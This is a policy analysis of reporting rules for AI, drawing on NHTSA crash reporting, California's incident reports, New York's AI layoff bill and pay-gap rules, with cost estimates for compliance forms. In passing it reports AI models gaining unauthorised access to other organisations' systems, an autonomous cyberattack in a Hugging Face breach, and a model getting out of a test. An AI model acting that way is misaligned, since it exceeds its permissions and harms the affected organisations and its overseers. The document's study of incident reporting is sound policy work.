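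The trigger for reporting a crash is much better than California's because it depends on facts such as whether an airbag went off, and nobody has to judge whether the crash demonstrates a materially increased risk. A company must report a possible qualifying crash when it receives notice of it, even if it hasn't verified the information or disagrees with it. The Institute for Law & AI recommends a similar approach for AI, under which a developer would report an autonomous cyberattack by one of its models even if the attack did no harm. The Hugging Face breach would clearly have qualified.

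NHTSA uses the reports to look for patterns that might reflect a safety defect, and it can investigate and force a recall. It can also catch an incomplete report, as a case involving Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, shows. In October 2023 a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Other officials had seen the video, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA needed a description of what happened after the impact, because an accurate date, location and record of the collision would not have revealed the dragging.

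That description is one of three fields that a company can ask NHTSA to keep from the public as confidential business information, along with the software version and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Consumer Reports (2026) objected that researchers and the public need the narratives to understand how crashes occur. Outsiders also need the software version to tell whether an update fixed a problem, and the operating conditions to tell whether the car failed in conditions it was designed for or was operating outside them.

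Comparing companies by their crash counts is also a mistake, because NHTSA doesn't collect the number of vehicles a company operates or how far they drive. Suppose one company reports 60 crashes over 50 million miles and another reports 12 over 4 million. The first had 1.2 crashes per million miles and the second had 3, so the company with fewer crashes had a rate two and a half times as high. Even that comparison would be unfair if one drove in central San Francisco and the other on empty suburban roads. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can work out its crash rate, but a company with a worse record has little reason to do the same. California's old disengagement reports included mileage, but companies could redefine what counted as a disengagement, which is hard to do with the crashes reported under the federal order.

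Counts also depend on how much data a company receives. In the first ten months of data, which NHTSA published in 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes involving driver assistance. Teslas send data to their manufacturer, but many other cars don't. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer without such data may learn of a crash only if the owner mentions it, and may never learn that driver assistance was on. Tesla's count must also be high partly because many of its cars were on the road with the feature in use, but nobody can calculate how much this contributed from the crash reports alone.

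An AI developer that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so ranking companies by number of reports would make the more careful one look worse. The Institute for Law & AI therefore recommends that any wider reporting duty also require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Reports would also need a measure of how much the AI was used, equivalent to miles driven for cars. One candidate is the number of hours agents worked with access to systems outside the company, which developers could probably get from their logs.

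A broad trigger also creates more paperwork. NHTSA changed its order in 2025 partly to reduce it, setting a minimum level of property damage for reporting minor crashes and no longer requiring several companies to report the same crash. Officials drafting an AI rule could start with a broad trigger and narrow it once they know which reports are useless, if they can change the rule without new legislation.

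### How much AI research AI does

None of these rules requires a developer to report how much of its research AI carries out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, says California will need to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research, which could make progress much faster.

Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites a securities filing in which Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that month. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

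The two figures changed at very different rates. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper were already citing a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. He may have defined the share differently, but the code figure appears to have barely moved while the research figure rose from almost nothing to a quarter. The share of code was already close to its ceiling, so it could no longer show how quickly the company's dependence on AI was growing.

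The research figure is more informative, but it is harder to check because it is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A model that rates work by a similar model may share its blind spots. The figure also depends heavily on what "led" means. Suppose a researcher decides to test a new mix of training data. Claude writes 950 of the 1,000 lines of code, runs the experiment for 36 hours and drafts a conclusion. The researcher spends four hours checking the conclusion and rejects it. AI did 95% of this project if measured by lines of code, 90% if measured by hours, and none if measured by who chose the question and decided the answer.

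A rival could therefore publish a figure that looked comparable but measured something else. It would also have reasons to pick a convenient definition, since a high share may impress investors and a low one could help it avoid any duties lawmakers later attached to the figure. Anthropic's figures at least show that a company can produce such a number repeatedly over time.

Regulators could get comparable figures by asking each developer to draw 200 completed research tasks at random every quarter and rate them against the same written definition, with outside reviewers rating some of them again. If 26% of all tasks met the definition, the estimate from the sample would usually be within about six percentage points. That is too rough to rank two companies at 24% and 28%, but enough to detect a rise from 1% to 26%. Reviewers would need access to confidential research, so the individual ratings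 would have to stay private even if the totals were published.

Developers volunteer much less about how other people use their models. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 disclosures, found an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The use and impact of models after release were among the subjects companies disclosed least about, along with training data and computing power. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers added new questions, including some on usage data, and scored several companies for the first time. Still, the results give little reason to expect developers to publish this information without a legal duty.

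### Confidential reports and public ones

Developers have good reasons to keep some reports private. A full account of how a model got out of a test might help someone repeat it, and a summary of internal risks could reveal an unannounced product to rivals. A list of hospitals that use the same model would interest criminals as well as regulators. Lawyers would also edit public filings as heavily as they edit annual reports.

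Confidential reporting makes the public depend on the expertise of whichever office receives the report. Arnold and Llerena observe that after the Hugging Face breach, many of the most useful questions came from academics, online sceptics and employees of AI companies, none of whom would have seen a confidential filing. California's emergency office can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but not to other developers exposed to the same failure, who may need them most urgently.

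A rule could require companies to send the full account of an incident to the regulator, followed within weeks by a short public notice. The notice would give the dates of the incident and the report, what the system had permission to do, who was affected and how long the company took to notice. None of those facts would help anyone cause a similar incident. With such a notice for the German wiki, outsiders could have judged whether OpenAI had delayed. The notice should also name the company so that readers can compare developers' records, which they won't be able to do with California's annual summaries because the state plans to remove the names.

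California's first summary is due in 2027. If no developer's incident met the threshold, the state would report zero incidents for 2026, a year in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their AI had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A legislator who saw only the summary might conclude that nothing had happened. New York's empty layoff checkboxes can mislead in the same way, but the mistake would matter more here because it could delay action until after a serious accident.

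The emergency office could reduce that risk by listing, beside the total, the publicly known incidents that fell outside the definition. It could also ask every covered developer with no incidents to report in a quarter to file a signed statement that it had looked and found none, so that any developer that filed nothing would be breaking the rule. NHTSA used to require a similar monthly report from each company, even when the company had nothing new to add, but dropped the requirement in 2025 to reduce the reporting burden on companies.

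## What reporting would cost

NHTSA gave up its monthly crash reports to spare companies the work, and anyone designing an AI reporting law has to make the same trade-off. US federal agencies must estimate the work a form creates, which they call burden. *Estimate burden*, an official guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act, explains that an agency multiplies the number of firms that must respond by how often they respond, the hours each response takes and the hourly cost of staff time, including benefits. The agency lists one-off costs, such as new software, separately. The Act doesn't bind New York, but the calculation works for any form.

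The hours that reporting takes are hard to estimate, as the EEOC's pay-data form shows. In 2016 the agency forecast that the form would cost employers $53.5 million a year. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2019), a Federal Register notice, it put the cost for 2017 at $614 million. The forecast mostly counted companies, while the later estimate counted reports, because a chain with 300 shops has to report on every shop.

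That was a sensible correction, but the EEOC seems to have overdone it. In its notice, the agency estimated that the average employer spends about five hours on the older headcount questions. For 90,000 employers at $32.44 an hour, that comes to 450,000 hours and about $15 million. Yet the notice gives a total of 9.2 million hours and $297 million, or nearly five hours for each of 1.9 million reports. The agency appears to have multiplied the time per employer by the number of reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019) and other employer groups called the new method more accurate, while the National Women's Law Center (2019) objected to "faulty and unexplained assumptions". The EEOC cited the burden when it dropped the pay questions.

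### Three forms for one insurer

The insurer with 2,000 staff and 42 AI systems could be required to tick a checkbox, fill in a form of counts, or complete a full register with written descriptions. The estimates below use an assumed staff cost of $90 an hour. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission used $65.38, based on 2017 wages, in a notice on the same Federal Register page as the EEOC's, and wages have risen a good deal since.

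The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Respondent Burden and Confidentiality Statement* gives ten minutes as the time to complete a survey on mass layoffs, which is a benchmark for the checkbox. If a personnel manager, the head of claims and a lawyer also spent an hour each deciding whether AI contributed, the total would be three hours and ten minutes of staff time.

For the counts, suppose the insurer has to review 200 layoffs, hires and vacancies, 120 of them in the claims department, at 15 minutes each. Adding up the answers and getting them signed takes another ten hours. In the first year, staff also spend 80 hours writing rules for what counts as AI-related and adding a field to the personnel system.

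Suppose staff need 12 hours per system to find its owner, question the vendor and record what it does in the register, then three hours a year to update each entry. The descriptions take another 30 hours a year, plus $10,000 for outside lawyers.

| Form | One-off hours | Yearly hours | First-year cost | Cost in later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkbox | 0 | 3 | $285 | $285 |
| Counts | 80 | 60 | $12,600 | $5,400 |
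| Register with descriptions | 504 | 156, plus lawyers | $69,400 | $24,040 |

A company of that size could easily afford any of these sums. The cost of complying with New York's bill would fall between the last two rows, since the bill requires counts and descriptions but not an entry for every system.

### What a threshold saves

Much of the work is the same for firms of any size. British officials found no link between an employer's size and the time it needed to recalculate its pay gap. A dental chain with 60 staff and one AI booking tool would still have to read the instructions, decide what counts and get a signature. If that takes ten hours and the chain has six staffing decisions to review, the counts would cost it $1,035 a year, or $17 per employee, compared with $2.70 per employee for the insurer. The gap would be wider for descriptions, because explaining how people oversee one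 tool can take nearly as long as explaining how they oversee forty.

Scaling the form of counts up to a whole state takes several more assumptions:

- 50,000 firms have more than fifty employees and must file. Together they employ 15 million people, some outside the state.
- Each firm spends ten hours a year plus 15 minutes per staffing decision, and makes one such decision for every ten employees.
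- Firm sizes follow the national pattern, in which a few large firms employ most workers. The figures for 100 and 500 are estimates that extend this pattern.
- Small listed companies, which the bill also covers, are too few to matter.

| Threshold | Filings | Employees covered | Firms' yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50,000 | 15 million | $79 million |
| 100 | 24,000 | 13.5 million | $52 million |
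| 500 | 4,300 | 10 million | $26 million |

Raising the threshold to 100 employees would remove about half the filings and a third of the cost, but would leave out a tenth of the employees covered. Raising it to 500 would remove over 90% of the filings and two-thirds of the cost, but would leave out a third of the employees. British figures fit this pattern. In the Government Equalities Office's *Employers in Great Britain, with at least 250 employees* (2016), firms with 250 to 499 staff made up half of the firms that had to report their pay gaps but employed an eighth of the workers.

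The first version of New York's bill set the threshold at 100 employees, so on these assumptions legislators roughly doubled the number of filers to cover another tenth of the workforce when they lowered it. They may still have had a reason to lower it, since a training official in Syracuse may care most about employers with 80 or 300 staff. S. 3108 leaves more room to adjust because it requires the Labor Secretary to keep private companies' duties proportionate to their size.

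### Forecasts and what happened

Britain's pay-gap rule is the closest comparison, because it requires a few figures once a year. When officials first asked employers what it would cost, those the rule would cover gave average estimates of £4,736 for software, £2,063 for training and £3,132 for publication. Officials telephoned some of them and concluded that they had priced far more complicated analyses than the rule required, such as a pay gap for every grade. The final forecast was £484 a year and about 15 hours, with no software cost. It left out the cost of lawyers and of any written explanation of the figures, because the law required neither. New York's bill requires written descriptions, so a forecast made the same way would have to include their cost.

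The Government Equalities Office's *Post-implementation review of the Equality Act 2010 (Gender Pay Gap Information) Regulations* (2023) confirmed a cost below £500, but officials calculated it by applying newer wages to the hours in the forecast, without measuring how long reporting took employers. The review does show that reporting got easier, as the share of employers who found it difficult fell from 30% to 15% in a year.

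Officials expected to spend £250,000 on the reporting website and £50,000 a year maintaining it, or about £400,000 over four years, but they spent £3.9 million. Most of the difference came from a decision to build a much better website than planned, which officials credit with keeping the public interested and employers compliant. New York's labor department would face the same choice between a cheap form and a more expensive one that rejects obvious errors.

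Estimates for the EU's AI Act are far higher, but they mostly cover work other than reporting. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the cost for a smaller firm with one high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS (2021), the research institute that supplied the underlying numbers, objected. It had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it, but only a firm without such a system would pay the full amount. The top of that range plus one year's maintenance comes to about €400,000. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended counting these costs. European Commission staff called counting them misleading because most companies that make AI already have such systems.

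*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) still gives €400,000 as an upper estimate of compliance costs. For large general-purpose models, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put compliance at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in the model. Nobody can check the estimates for high-risk systems against actual costs until the rules for those systems apply.

The SEC's climate rule never took effect, so its cost estimates were never tested. In its 2022 proposal, the SEC estimated that a larger company would pay $640,000 in the first year and $530,000 a year after that. It adopted a weaker version in March 2024, suspended it a month later and stopped defending it in court in 2025. Both the climate rule and the AI Act ask for much more than a count of jobs, so opponents of a reporting form can't fairly cite the cost of those rules as the cost of the form.

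### Costs that appear on no form

The Business Council of New York State argues that the bill could expose trade secrets but offers no figures or examples. That could happen if a published total covered only one company, such as the only large insurer in Syracuse. Statistical agencies routinely withhold such totals, and the labor department could do the same, though the bill doesn't require it to. A rival would gain little from a statewide figure. The federal bill poses a greater risk to listed companies because it might make their individual figures public, but many already tell investors how much work their AI does.

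Lawsuits could cost more than the paperwork. Suppose the insurer's register shows that adjusters spend a median of 40 seconds on each refusal, and that this raises the annual chance of a $2 million settlement by one percentage point. The expected cost is $20,000 a year, nearly as much as the register. But the settlement would go to customers, some of whom the insurer had wrongly refused, so it isn't simply a loss to society. In Britain, some employers feared that publishing pay gaps would bring equal-pay claims, though none could estimate the cost. But the British review found that listed companies' shares fell by only about 0.35% over three days after the first reports, then recovered within four days, and that 81% of employers noticed little or no reaction from staff.

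The council also predicts a "chilling effect" on the use of AI. The best measurements of how a technology rule affects business come from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites studies which found that the law cut technology firms' profits by 2.1% and firms' data storage by 26%, while raising production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%. Small firms bore most of the cost. But the GDPR restricts what firms may do with data, so Britain's pay-gap rule, which only requires reporting, is a better guide. One study of it found no apparent effect on profits.

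A register could still discourage small purchases, because companies would have to pay to report each system. At the insurer's rates, each new tool costs $1,080 to enter and $270 a year to update. A dental chain would hesitate to buy a booking tool that saved it $800 a year. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring entries only for systems that make decisions about people or money.

### The inventory firms need anyway

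Supporters can reply that a well-run company should already know which AI systems it has. Under the official method, agencies aren't supposed to count work that firms do in the ordinary course of business, so if the insurer would have built an inventory anyway, the estimate would exclude the 504 one-off hours, or $45,360. Commission staff made the same argument about quality management systems.

The strength of this argument depends on how many firms would have kept a list anyway. Many private firms probably don't have a complete one, since the IRS missed systems despite having a written policy. Some will build one for other reasons. Law360's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026) advises employers to put someone in charge of judging whether AI affects staffing decisions and to document the answers, even though S. 3108 is only a bill.

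AI should also make the work cheaper. An agent could search the insurer's contracts, invoices and logs for AI products and draft an entry for each one. If staff then needed three hours per system instead of twelve, the one-off work would fall from 504 hours to 126. Companies already use automated tools to work out their duties under the AI Act, and *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes them as an economical option for small firms without legal expertise. AI would save less on the counts, because a manager's reason for leaving a post empty may not be in any file an agent can search.

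### Two rules for one layoff

If both bills became law and the insurer were a listed company, it would review the same 200 staffing decisions twice. It would apply the "substantially due" test in quarterly federal reports and the "in full or in part" test in an annual New York report. The four federal filings would take 90 hours and the New York filing 60, or 150 hours and $13,500 in total. With one form that had a column for each test, staff would open each file once and might spend five more minutes on the second answer. That would take about 107 hours, or $9,600. As a precedent, the EEOC and the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors have shared EEO-1 headcount data to avoid asking employers twice.

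The insurer might also have to complete New York's layoff checkbox, file California's longer notice and comply with several states' rules on AI in hiring. Each requires slightly different information, so the insurer couldn't simply reuse its answers.

The Business Council expects federal law to override New York's bill, which it says would create an "expensive, short-lived compliance structure". A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with national policy. If 50,000 firms spent an average of 30 hours each on setup, the total cost would be $135 million, and a federal override a year later would waste most of it. The council's objection therefore applies mainly to a complicated form, because a short one would take less time to set up.

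### How much better a decision would have to be

Federal agencies must balance a form's burden against what the White House's *Estimating Paperwork Burden* (1999) calls "practical utility". One way is to ask how much a particular decision would have to improve to justify that burden.

New York's counts would cost firms $79 million a year on the assumptions above. Set-up work, spread over five years, would add $27 million a year, and the state might spend another $2 million, for a total of $108 million a year. If training for the right occupation raises a worker's later earnings by $20,000 more than training for the wrong one, the counts would have to move 5,400 training places a year from wrong occupations to right ones to cover that cost. That is more than a quarter of the places in a state that retrains 20,000 people a year. The filings would also have to cause those moves, which the state's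 own wage records might have prompted anyway.

Senator George Borrello, who voted against the bill, told colleagues that if the labor department wants to know about AI and jobs, "They can do a survey," the Post-Journal reported. Asking a fresh sample of 2,000 firms the same questions every year would cost about $11 million on the same assumptions, so the survey would need to improve only about 530 places. It would be much less useful to the official in Syracuse because it would include so few local firms.

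New York's layoff checkbox costs far less. At $285 each, the 162 employers that left it blank would have spent about $46,000 in total, and officials learned almost nothing about AI from their answers.

A narrow question to the right firms is much more likely to be worth its cost. Suppose a state asks 80 insurers how often staff reverse their models' refusals, and each insurer needs 20 hours to answer, for a total cost of $144,000. If the average wrongly refused claim is worth $2,000, the question covers that cost once it leads to 72 corrected refusals, not counting the cost of sending examiners. Part of that $2,000 only moves from the insurer to the customer. Even if just a tenth of it is a gain to society, the state needs 720 corrections, or nine per insurer. The example insurer refuses about 29,000 claims a year.
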